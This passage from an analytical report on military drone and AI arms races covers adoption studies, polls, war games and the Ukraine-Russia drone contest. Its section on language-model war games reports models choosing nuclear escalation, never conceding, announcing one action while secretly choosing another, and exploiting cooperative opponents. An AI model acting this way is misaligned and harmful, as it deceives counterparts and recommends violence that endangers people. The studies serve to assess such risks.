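Researchers can avoid the problem of total budgets by recording which states have a particular weapon. In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) compiled the first systematic data set on the spread of drones and used it to test whether states adopt drones because they have a stronger interest in them or because they have the capacity to get them. They found some support for both explanations. States facing security threats, including territorial disputes and terrorism, were more likely to seek drones. Democracies and full autocracies were more likely to have drone programmes than regimes in between. Technological capacity strongly predicted which states got the most sophisticated models.

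Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, tracked which states pursued and obtained armed drones each year from 1994 to 2019. They found that threats such as terrorism were only part of the explanation. Regime type made no clear difference until about 2010, but after that non-democracies became more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones. Horowitz and colleagues attribute this change mainly to supply. China had started exporting armed drones, while the United States sold them to very few allies, and most of the states that obtained them in the following decade bought Chinese ones. There was also some evidence that prestige mattered, because states seeking higher status were more likely to pursue armed drones.

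No single cause best explains why states adopt drones. Capacity matters most for advanced drones that a state has to build itself. Once a willing seller appears, capacity matters less and access to the seller matters more. Threats help explain which governments want drones.

A state can face a threat from an opponent that has no drones, though. A government fighting insurgents may want armed drones even if the insurgents have none, in which case it isn't matching them. A territorial dispute is closer to a case of matching, but the state may feel threatened by its neighbour's tanks. To test for matching, researchers would need to check whether a state becomes more likely to acquire drones in the years after its rival does.

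Even that test could mislead if drones became easier to obtain over time. Suppose every state ignores its rival and has a 2 per cent chance of obtaining armed drones in any year before Chinese exports begin, and a 20 per cent chance in any year afterwards. Most of the years that follow a rival's purchase will fall in the later period, when every state is more likely to obtain drones. An analyst who pooled all the years would find that states whose rivals had drones were several times more likely to get their own, although no state had reacted to another. To avoid this error, the analyst would have to compare states whose rivals had recently obtained drones with other states in the same year.

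These results fit Sharkey's explanation at least as well as Omohundro's. In Sharkey's account, many armies acquire robots because the technology becomes cheaper and more available. The records also end in 2019, before Turkey became a leading exporter and before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They show who obtained drones, but not how capable the software was or whether anyone shortened the trials.

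### What the public wants when others are building

Survey experiments allow a cleaner comparison because researchers control what each person is told about a rival. A computer randomly assigns people different versions of a question. If support for a weapon is higher among those who read that another country is developing it, the difference must be due to either that information or chance.

Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who worked on both drone studies, did this with autonomous weapons in a 2016 article on the politics of the killer robots debate. He surveyed a convenience sample of Americans, chosen because they were easy to recruit and not representative of the population. When the question gave no context, 48 per cent opposed such weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. Support for developing them was significantly higher among people who read that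 other countries or non-state groups were doing so. Answers also varied with whether the question said the weapons would protect American troops and whether it said they were more effective than the alternatives.

Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found majority opposition, objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. She argued that Horowitz had led people towards approval by presenting hypothetical benefits but no hypothetical harms, such as dead civilians or malfunctioning robots. In her survey, Carpenter had simply asked people how they felt and why. Supporters mostly wanted to protect their own forces, while opponents tended to give moral reasons.

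Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he wanted to know how much opposition would remain once people heard the arguments politicians were likely to use, and that he had not tried to measure the public conscience. He had also told some respondents that the weapons were no more effective than others. He left out a version in which they were less effective because Carpenter had already established that people were opposed.

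Their dispute was mainly about international law, where campaigners had cited public conscience as a reason for a ban. For the study of arms races, a leading question can be realistic. In 1909 the British public heard about German dreadnoughts from newspapers and politicians who wanted more British ships, and "we want eight and we won't wait" became a popular slogan. But a fuller experiment would also tell some respondents that rivals had agreed to hold back. Without that, an experiment can show that a rival's weapons increase support, but not whether a rival's restraint would reduce it.

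Two later polls measured how a rival's development of military AI affects public support for it. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, asked 2,000 adult internet users in August 2018 whether "AI technologies" should be developed for warfare, and then whether they should be if adversaries were already developing them. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025, and Vigers and Lall reported their answers on AI-enabled autonomous weapons in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*.

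| Poll | No rival mentioned: support | No rival mentioned: oppose | Others developing them: support | Others developing them: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings, 2018 | 30% | 39% | 45% | 25% |
| Gallup, 2025 | 39% | 48% | 53% | 32% |

The two polls were worded differently, so the higher figures for 2025 may not show a trend. But support rose by almost the same amount in both, 15 points in 2018 and 14 in 2025. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that strong support in the Gallup poll roughly doubled, from 12 to 25 per cent. The headline names China, but Vigers and Lall describe the question as being about "other nations".

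In these polls, a quarter of respondents in 2018 and nearly a third in 2025 still opposed American development of military AI when others were developing it. Horowitz therefore overstated the effect when he said, in a lecture reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that people's moral "qualms go away" once adversaries are developing and deploying the technology. Most supporters also didn't need a rival to persuade them. In the Gallup poll, 39 per cent were in favour before anyone mentioned other nations and 53 per cent were afterwards, so matching can account for only about a quarter of the later support, if few people changed their minds in the other direction.

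That calculation may underestimate the effect of rivals, because people can have rivals in mind even when a question doesn't mention them. In the Gallup survey, 87 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, so many of the 39 per cent may already have been thinking of China. On the other hand, Brookings asked its two questions one after the other, and people who saw the condition change may have guessed that their answer should change too. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, also had an interest in the subject. It was founded by Eric Schmidt, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, and campaigns for the United States to stay ahead in AI.

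The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded, commissioned a poll on autonomous weapons from the research company Ipsos. In December 2020 the poll found 62 per cent opposed and 21 per cent in favour across 28 countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). The question did not mention rivals, and a large minority might change sides if it did.

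*AI on the Battlefield?*, a 2025 preprint, again used random assignment, with 2,500 American respondents. Support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when respondents were told that rivals were already developing them, which agrees with Horowitz's result nine years earlier. Support also rose when they were told that allies were developing them. The preprint presents its results as evidence that security fears can override a taboo, but an ally's weapons are not normally a threat. People may also take another country's decision as a sign that the weapons work or are acceptable, or may dislike falling behind. A much larger effect for rivals than for allies would point to fear, while effects of similar size would suggest imitation.

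The preprint also found that competition from other countries made no difference to support for international limits on military AI. Wanting to match a rival is consistent with wanting a treaty, as the stag hunt shows. CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, found a similar combination of views when it gave Americans arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Majorities of 60 to 64 per cent found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including that restraint could give enemies an advantage, but 74 per cent still favoured working for a ban with an international agency to enforce it.

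Most of this evidence is American, but for *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026 (China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system had the least support in every country. Across all six uses, the best predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by a hawkish view of military force.

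In the European countries, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. This would be expected if publics wanted to match a rival, but respondents were asked whether Russia behaves responsibly, not what weapons it has. People who distrust Russia may also differ in other ways that affect their answers. The survey did not cover Ukraine, Russia, Israel or India, where the question is more immediate.

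Jungherr and colleagues were surprised to find that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. They suggest that some respondents may regard military AI as a strategic necessity. But the questions about risk concerned unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence, and none mentioned a foreign army. Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey puts to them, which would raise their scores on both scales.

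In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues report an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons than the others, but information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. The researchers varied who the enemy was but not which weapons it was building, so this result doesn't contradict the studies of rivals' weapons.

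Poll respondents can say they want autonomous weapons without giving up other public spending to pay for them, and many have never thought about the subject before. Officials and officers make the actual decisions, with secret information and their careers at stake. Research on American officers and cadets has concentrated on how far they trust a machine's recommendations, which matters for how they would use AI but not for whether a rival's progress would make them buy it. The polls on rivals also measure support for developing a weapon, not for skipping a year of trials to get it sooner. Omohundro's claim is about skipping trials, which a public that supports the weapon might still oppose.

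### War games with people

In a war game, players act as governments or commanders in an invented crisis. They face consequences within the game and opponents who are trying to outwit them, so their choices are somewhat more realistic than survey answers.

In a 2022 study, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg used war games to examine how drones affect escalation. Different groups of players faced similar crises, but in some the enemy shot down a crewed aircraft and in others a drone. Players who had lost a drone generally retaliated less. Drones may therefore make each incident less dangerous, but a government that expects incidents to stay small may be more willing to risk them.

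RAND, an American research organisation, reported in 2020 on a game about a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous systems. The players changed how much independence they gave their machines partly to signal resolve, a use of autonomy that has little to do with its performance. The machines' speed also led to escalation that the players had not intended. This supports Scharre's concern about fighting at machine speed, but it was one game with a small group of experts, and another group might have played differently.

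Games like these start with weapons already in service, so they cannot show why governments acquire them. To study matching, researchers could give each team a budget over several simulated years and randomly vary what it learned about the other side's programme. They could then see whether a report of a rival's drone led teams to spend more, copy the drone, develop a countermeasure or shorten testing. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han partly follows this design, but its players were individuals in an abstract game rather than officials with a weapon to test.

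### War games between language models

Games with experts are slow and expensive to repeat, so some researchers have instead put large language models in the role of governments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues simulated eight fictional nations, with the same model controlling all eight in each run. They tested five models, all now several generations old: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

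Each simulation lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, each nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade agreements and disarmament to nuclear attack. Another model then described the consequences. One scenario began with an invasion, another with a cyberattack and the third with no incident. Rivera and colleagues ran each model ten times in each scenario, for a total of 150 simulations.

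The software also kept a score for each nation's military capacity, adding 1 when the nation built up its forces and subtracting 1 when it disarmed. Average capacity rose steadily for all five models in all three scenarios, even though disarming improved a nation's political stability and its appeal abroad. Rivera and colleagues call this an arms-race dynamic and speculate that the models equated military spending with security.

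A rising average is ambiguous in the same way as the budgets discussed earlier. Eight nations might build up because each reacts to the others, or because the model tends to build up whatever its rivals do. In one piece of written reasoning, GPT-3.5, playing a nation called Red, gave Purple's new nuclear weapons as a reason to strengthen Red's forces. In the same turn, it launched a full nuclear attack on Purple. A proper test would rerun the simulation without the rivals' build-ups and check whether Red still armed.

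The simulation can't test whether a race speeds development either, because its actions take effect without delay. A nation that decides to strengthen its forces has stronger ones by the next day, with no prototype testing or engineering delays.

Some models were much more violent than others. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In the scenario without an initial incident, nuclear attacks made up 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions and 7 per cent of actions by the GPT-4 version without safety training, which once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Such differences make it hard to treat any one model as a stand-in for a government. Rivera and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and warn that the results may depend on how they worded the instructions.

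Some researchers also note that people tend to be more cautious than language models in similar games. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, recounts in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) that other researchers compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. Payne then tested newer models in longer games.

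GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, one with better technology and the other with stronger conventional forces. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, 21 games and 329 turns in all. On each turn, each side announced what it intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could be different. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the software occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

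| Share of games in which the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from simulated accidents, although it had already chosen very extreme actions before the accidents happened. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. None of the models chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when losing badly. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

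The effect of deadlines is somewhat relevant to arms races. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time it faced another model. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it used nuclear weapons every time and won 75 per cent of its games against the other models. Its behaviour under a deadline resembles that of the desperate laggards in the formal models. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the scenario.

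The players already had their arsenals, so these games are about escalation in a crisis, not building weapons. An earlier tournament by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros is closer to the theory of arms races, because the models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Over almost 32,000 decisions, Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when exploited. The same payoffs could therefore lead two models to race each other or leave only one of them holding back, depending on how their developers had trained them.

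Agreement between these simulations and theories of international relations is also weaker evidence for the theories than it seems. Payne finds support for Jervis's work on misperception, among other theories. But the models' training text probably includes Jervis, his critics and many histories of the Cold War, so a model that behaves as Jervis describes may be reproducing descriptions of states from that text. Rivera and colleagues similarly suggest that their models escalated because scholars have written more about how conflicts escalate than about how they de-escalate.

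The models' tendencies could still matter if officials consult them. The US Defense Department was already testing five language models for military planning in 2023. A model that never recommends a concession, or that treats more weapons as more security, might lead a government to arm even if its rival had done nothing new. Payne argues that simulations can help strategists only if researchers calibrate them against how people reason. Researchers can do this for a crisis by having people play the same game as the models, but for a ten-year weapons programme they can compare the models only with real governments, few of which have released their recent records.

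## Battlefield observation: the drone contest between Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine and Russia had few drones when Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022. By mid-2026 small drones were inflicting about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, which includes interviews with 38 soldiers, engineers and officials. The two armies have responded to each other's new weapons within months, a pace that yearly budgets would not show. But most of the evidence comes from governments at war, companies that sell drones, and soldiers describing their own stretch of the front.

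### Moves and countermoves

The main weapon on both sides is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small explosive-carrying aircraft, usually with four rotors, which a pilot flies into the target while watching its camera feed through goggles. Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council says these drones appeared at the front in 2023 because artillery ammunition was short (*Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year*, 2026). *As Russia's fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (Kyiv Independent, 2025) reports that Ukraine used them first, and that Russia copied them and increased production. Russia probably followed within a year, though neither account gives an exact date.

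An ordinary FPV drone needs a radio link to receive commands and send back video, and a jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequency. The noise drowns out the signal near the target, where the drone is close to the jammer and far from its pilot. It is unclear which side started the jamming, and each often jams its own drones by mistake. The Christian Science Monitor reported that by 2024, jammers that had once protected only valuable equipment were common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles. In July 2024, a Ukrainian official said jamming had cut the hit rate of most FPV units to between 30 and 50 per cent.

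Both sides responded by changing frequencies. In 2023 most FPV drones used bands near 868 and 915 megahertz, according to Molloy, but by 2025 they might use anything from 300 or 400 to 1,200 megahertz. Spreading a jammer's power evenly over 900 megahertz instead of 45 leaves a twentieth as much on each frequency, so defenders needed many more jammers. Drones also switched from analogue video, which an enemy could watch on an ordinary receiver, to digital links that hop between frequencies.

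New fixes in this contest often appear within days, according to *UAVs* (2026), a study by the London research institute IISS. Software can keep a drone model useful only until its hardware reaches its limits, and then the army needs a new model. An analysis on The Republic of Agora (April 2024) described a slower pace, with new software, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks.

Long-range drones went through a similar cycle. Russia's Shahed-type drones, based on an Iranian design, use satellite navigation to reach distant targets. Their antennas have several elements, which together can cancel signals from a jammer's direction. An antenna can generally cancel one fewer jammer than it has elements. Russia first used four-element antennas from Iran, then its own. Ukraine still misled some of the drones, and Russia began fitting Chinese antennas with 16 elements.

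Jammers have no effect on a drone controlled by fibre-optic cable, because it has no radio link. The drone unrolls a cable about as thin as a hair, which carries both commands and video. The spool makes the drone heavier, slower and easier to shoot down, and the discarded fibre glints in the sun and can lead the enemy to the pilot.

Russia was clearly the first to use these drones, but sources disagree about when. Espreso, a Ukrainian broadcaster, dates the first cases to March 2024, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, to that spring. Russian sources say the best-known model was first used in combat on 13 August 2024, in Russia's Kursk region, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (2024). Ukrainian troops recorded their first cases only that autumn, in the Sumy region, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on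 rise*. Some of these dates may refer to isolated trials and others to regular use. August is the best supported, because by 1 September an outside analyst quoted in Euronews' *Ukraine war* (2024) could recognise the drones from their unusually clear video.

Ukrainian soldiers captured one of Russia's fibre-optic drones and studied it to adapt the technology, SOFX reported. But CEPA says Kyiv did not at first think it needed such drones. Ukraine unveiled its own fibre spool in late February 2025, about six months after the fighting in Kursk began. In March, a prominent Ukrainian commander estimated that only one in ten Ukrainian drone units was using the technology effectively. The Association of Old Crows, a society for electronic warfare specialists, says Ukraine followed "shortly after" Russia, which is true of prototypes but not of most units.

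Russia's lead in fibre-optic drones gave it some advantage in the Kursk salient, which it retook in 2025. A Ukrainian medic told the Kyiv Independent that the drones had watched every supply route into the salient and that logistics "just collapsed". Russia also used guided bombs, repeated infantry assaults and North Korean troops there, so nobody can say how much the drones contributed. Still, Shulman and Armstrong's remark about lagging safely did not cover cases like this one.

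Software offered another way around jamming. Russian jammers around valuable targets typically reach only 200 to 300 metres, so a drone that can steer itself over that distance depends less on its pilot. Russia may have been first with this too. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a December 2023 report on Nvidia computing modules that Russia's Lancet drone uses to recognise targets at the end of its flight. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million it built that year, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The newsletter Trench Art dates Ukraine's large-scale use of such software to 2025 for FPV drones and 2026 for longer-range ones.

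Russian engineers responded to jamming by controlling drones through fibre-optic cable. They had considered automated targeting, but found that it needed expensive hardware and was often less reliable than a good pilot. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre had turned out far more effective. Wartime pressure favoured whatever worked soonest, and for a while that was a drone under human control all the way to the target.

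Ukraine uses interceptor drones against Russia's Shaheds because there are too many Shaheds to shoot down with expensive missiles. Its procurement agency delivered almost 950 interceptors a day in December 2025, according to *In December–January, Defense Forces received over 1,500 interceptor drones day* (2026). *Ukraine doubles supplies of interceptor drones for air defense* (2026) reports that by spring the army had received twice as many in 2026 as in all of 2025. It also reports the defence minister's statement that interceptors shot down over 33,000 Russian drones in March, which is the ministry's own count of its programme's success.

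Russia has made its drones harder to intercept. Some Shaheds now have jet engines and make evasive manoeuvres, according to Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025) describes others that fly higher, beyond the reach of small arms, alongside cheap decoys that use up Ukraine's air defences. This closely matches Omohundro's expectation that defensive drones would lead to better offensive ones.

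### What the software does and what people decide

CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes a widely used guidance system called VGI-9. The pilot flies the drone to the area and looks for a target in the video. If jamming interrupts the flight, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone has passed through the jamming. Once the pilot confirms a target and locks the system onto it, the drone steers itself the rest of the way. The pilot can still make small corrections if the radio link survives.

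Since a person selects the target, this is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. But if the link fails after the lock-on, nobody can call off the attack, even if a civilian walks up to the vehicle. Other systems also suggest targets. One of them, ZIR, detects vehicles and people from about a kilometre away. Its maker wants to build drones that search an assigned zone and attack by themselves. IISS mentions claims that a Ukrainian drone, GOGOL-M, can already identify and attack targets without a person, but says confirmed details are limited.

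Kate Bondar, a CSIS researcher, told the Kyiv Independent that Ukrainian software could tell a tank from a person but could not tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Most of the software's training video comes from cheap analogue cameras, and a small drone cannot carry much computing power. She also suspected that much of the talk about AI was marketing.

The claimed improvement in hit rates deserves similar caution. CSIS's interviewees said automated final guidance raised success from 10 or 20 per cent to 70 or 80 per cent, so that hitting a target could take one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since a hit rate of 12 per cent means about eight drones per hit and 75 per cent means 1.3, but they come from the same interviews. A manufacturer, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, reported a rise from 20 to 80 per cent in one brigade that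 used his product. If most units already hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time without such guidance, as the official quoted in 2024 said, the improvement would be closer to a doubling.

None of these sources describes a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. The best units may have received it first, and it works best against large targets such as tanks. One soldier who had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and did badly against vehicles on uneven ground. It seems well established that automated guidance helps against jamming, but not how much it helps.

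### How many drones each side makes

Production figures mix plans, orders, output and deliveries, and some count only FPV drones while others include every type.

| Year | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 5,000 drones made | No reliable total |
| 2023 | No comparable total; plan announced for 1 million | No reliable total |
| 2024 | Nearly 2 million drones made | No reliable total |
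| 2025 | Target of 4.5 million drones | About 4.3 million FPV drones, implied by Ukrainian estimates |
| 2026 | 8–9 million FPV drones expected | 7.3 million FPV drones planned, according to Ukrainian intelligence |

RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'* gives 4.5 million as Ukraine's 2025 target for drones of all types. Molloy gives the same number as the country's output of FPV drones alone that year, so she may have reported the target as actual production. She also says the army used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with nearly 2 million built.

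The estimate of 8 to 9 million FPV drones for 2026 comes from Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, in РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*. It is plausible because Ukraine's security council put the industry's capacity at over 8 million in January. Deliveries have certainly grown. The defence ministry said in October 2026 that it had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. The headline of Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) overstates this rise, which was almost 270 per cent, and mislabels deliveries to the ministry as production. By October, FPV contracts signed in 2026 exceeded the total for all of 2025 by 54 per cent, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026).

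The figures for Russia are even less reliable. *Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones* attributes the plan for 7.3 million FPV drones to Ukrainian military intelligence, and Ukraine's General Staff says this is 3 million more than in 2025. Ukraine has a motive to exaggerate, since a larger threat strengthens its case for foreign aid. But Russia's deputy defence minister, Alexei Krivoruchko, also said in July 2026 that drone deliveries had more than doubled since 2025, according to *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025* (2026), published by the state outlet Sputnik, which gave no totals. Because the two enemies have different reasons to lie, their agreement makes it fairly safe to conclude that Russian supply is rising fast, even if the totals are unreliable.

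There are far fewer long-range drones. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) cites leaked documents describing a Russian carbon-fibre plant that could supply bodies for 28,000 more Shahed-type drones a year and raise output by 78 per cent by 2029. If both figures describe the same increase, output before it was about 36,000 a year.

### Why the contest moves so fast

An FPV pilot learns within minutes how a drone performs against a capable enemy, often with video of what went wrong, while designers of a peacetime weapon may wait years to find out. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements that dated from the early 2010s, when jamming was rarely a problem in Iraq and Afghanistan. Russian jammers defeated it in 2022. Over the next two years, Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times and developed a model that resists jamming and can navigate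 without satellites.

Small drones also use cameras, motors and batteries that anyone can buy from civilian suppliers, and much of the image-recognition software is free. Azhnyuk's company sells an AI vision module for about $70. Ukrainian units could order fibre spools on the shopping site AliExpress. Because Russia and Ukraine draw on many of the same suppliers, a lead in hardware tends to be short. CSIS's interviewees thought an enemy could copy hardware in weeks, but that encryption would protect software for longer.

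Ukraine's drone procurement is decentralised, and units can order some types from an online marketplace without waiting for the ministry. Only about a tenth of its current drone makers worked in or near the field before 2022. The drawbacks are uneven quality and poor standardisation. Russia's more centralised industry helps it expand production of a proven design. But its fibre-optic drone came from a project founded by Aleksey Chadaev, a political scientist turned volunteer, so freedom to improvise mattered in Russia too.

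Both armies tolerate failure in FPV drones because the drones are cheap and carry no crew, and the next version can fix the fault. A peacetime ministry would probably cancel a missile that missed eight times out of nine. IISS notes that large long-range drones change more gradually, through upgrades to an existing design. The pace of the FPV contest is therefore a poor guide to how fast robotic ships or combat aircraft will develop, since they are too expensive to lose in the thousands.

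Ukraine still tests its drones, which need certification before they enter service. *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment of all kinds in the first eight months of 2026. That is more than six a day, but the figure doesn't measure how thorough the trials were. There is little sign that developers wanted longer trials. An engineer in the Azov Brigade said in 2025 that quality mattered more than quantity, but he was worried about whether soldiers knew how to use fibre-optic drones, not about fielding them too soon. Most developers in this war seem to want their weapons in service as soon as possible, so the war offers little support for Omohundro's claim about schedules.

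### Matching or wartime need?

Ukraine and Russia are clearly matching each other in some ways. Ukraine examined a captured fibre-optic drone and then produced its own. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, says Russia also copies Ukrainian equipment, tactics and organisation. Both sides also cite the other's numbers. Syrskyi said Ukraine takes Russia's production plans "into account in our own planning", and Krivoruchko said Russia had doubled its deliveries "to ensure superiority over the enemy". These statements support Omohundro's first premise, though both men were speaking in public and had reason to impress their audience.

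Wartime need explains much of the rest. If Russia lost all its drones, Ukraine could stop making interceptors, but it would still want FPV drones, which it uses mainly against soldiers and vehicles. Firsov says the number of FPV drones has forced Russia to attack in groups of two to four men instead of 30 to 50. Ukraine would also want automated guidance, because Russia would still have jammers and roughly three times as many people to draw on. Military and industry officials told CSIS that their central goal was to take soldiers out of direct combat. They also wanted drones that people could learn to fly in a day.

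Ukraine therefore developed interceptors and fibre-optic drones in large part because of Russian drones, while the enormous growth in its FPV production was due more to the shortage of shells and soldiers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats the drone war as confirmation that one side's use of a weapon compels the other to respond. Its theory predicts growth from dozens of drones to thousands a month, but a shortage of artillery shells would also explain that growth. In the contest between jammers and drones, each side reacted to the other by defeating its equipment rather than by acquiring the same equipment.

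The war also can't show how much a rival speeds up development in peacetime, because the fighting brought casualties, combat videos and emergency budgets that peacetime rivalry doesn't. Hostility alone had a much smaller effect than fighting. The two countries had been hostile since 2014, yet in early 2022 neither had anything like the drone force it built over the next three years.

### Do smaller wars speed up the great powers?

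Kempkey and colleagues ask whether wars other than those between great powers add to the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. They include civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a smaller state, so the war in Ukraine counts. They argue, among other things, that such wars make military AI develop and spread faster, and that this contributes to an arms race between great powers and makes war between them more likely. They consider the evidence for faster development and spread strong. They are much less sure that this raises the risk of great-power war, an effect they call "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest".

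As evidence of how weapons spread, Kempkey and colleagues report that China provides an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and that North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Iran's Shahed designs are tested in Ukraine, and Iran applies the lessons to weapons it later gives to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. Kempkey and colleagues also say the war has cut development cycles from years to months, although they note that neither side has fielded fully autonomous swarms.

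They raise several objections to their own argument. Cheap drones may favour defence, which would make war less tempting. Scharre argues that "arms race" is the wrong label, because AI is a general-purpose technology and military spending on it has not grown abnormally fast, as it would in a true race. Arms races do not always lead to war, and much current investment in autonomous weapons may have little to do with any particular small war.

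Only the last of these objections bears directly on whether Ukraine has made the great powers develop weapons faster. It is serious, because by 2010 American planners were already calling for autonomy, long before anyone could learn from the war in Ukraine. The war may have changed which weapons the great powers want more than how soon they get them. Outside governments have nonetheless taken an interest in Ukraine's drone war. Britain has signed an agreement with Kyiv to use battlefield data in developing drone swarms, and the US Army has ordered Ukrainian FPV drones, though one reported contract was for only 1,320.

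Fibre-optic drones have spread to the Middle East. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Hezbollah was adopting them by April 2026, about 20 months after Russia first used them on a large scale. This supports the claim about spread, but because Hezbollah is not a great power, it doesn't show that a great power sped up its development.

Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 looks less like imitation. Israel used small drones against Iranian air defences only weeks after Ukraine had used similar ones against Russian bombers, which left little time to copy the idea. IISS also points out that their purposes were nearly opposite. Ukraine used drones because its crewed aircraft could not reach the targets, while Israel used them to clear the way for its crewed aircraft.

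Some groups learned to use drones before they could have learned much from Ukraine. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. Kempkey and colleagues note that this rise came before reports that cartel members were joining Ukraine's foreign legion to train as drone pilots. Cheaper technology is a simpler explanation for the rise, as in Sharkey's account.

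Governments may also draw the wrong lessons. Molloy urges Australia and NATO members to adopt Ukraine's rapid cycle of innovation. RUSI warns NATO against replacing traditional firepower with drones, since Ukraine was still slowly losing ground despite being among the world's best at using them. FPV operators interviewed by IISS or others said that accurate artillery, where available, would often be faster, cheaper and more effective. Drones also filled a gap left by air forces that could not operate safely over enemy territory. A great power with plenty of shells and aircraft therefore needs drones less.

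The war could even slow some of Russia's military preparations. RUSI points out that the more Russia concentrates on stopping Ukrainian drones, the less it can train and equip its forces to counter NATO's traditional strengths.

Kempkey and colleagues also suggest that smaller wars might push armies to deploy AI systems they cannot fully control, because time is short and safety measures slow deployment. They call this the most speculative part of their argument, and note that armies also want weapons that behave predictably. Ukrainian practice partly supports that reservation. The Kyiv Independent reported that there was no chance of Ukraine soon letting its long-range drones choose their own targets, because the drones spend so much time flying over Russian cities.

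## National programmes and budgets in the United States, China and Russia

A government at peace has no battlefield results to justify its robotic weapons, so it makes its case in strategies, speeches and budget requests. These are dated, and sometimes name the foreign weapon that worried the government. But a ministry asking for money has its own reasons to mention a rival, so a programme's timing and design are better evidence of its motive than its stated purpose is.

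### The Third Offset

In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, then US defense secretary, announced what became known as the Third Offset Strategy. An offset strategy makes up for a rival's advantage in one area with an advantage in another. The United States relied on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet armies in the 1950s, and on guided weapons, sensors and stealth aircraft from the 1970s. The third offset would rely on robotics, autonomy and AI that helps commanders make decisions.

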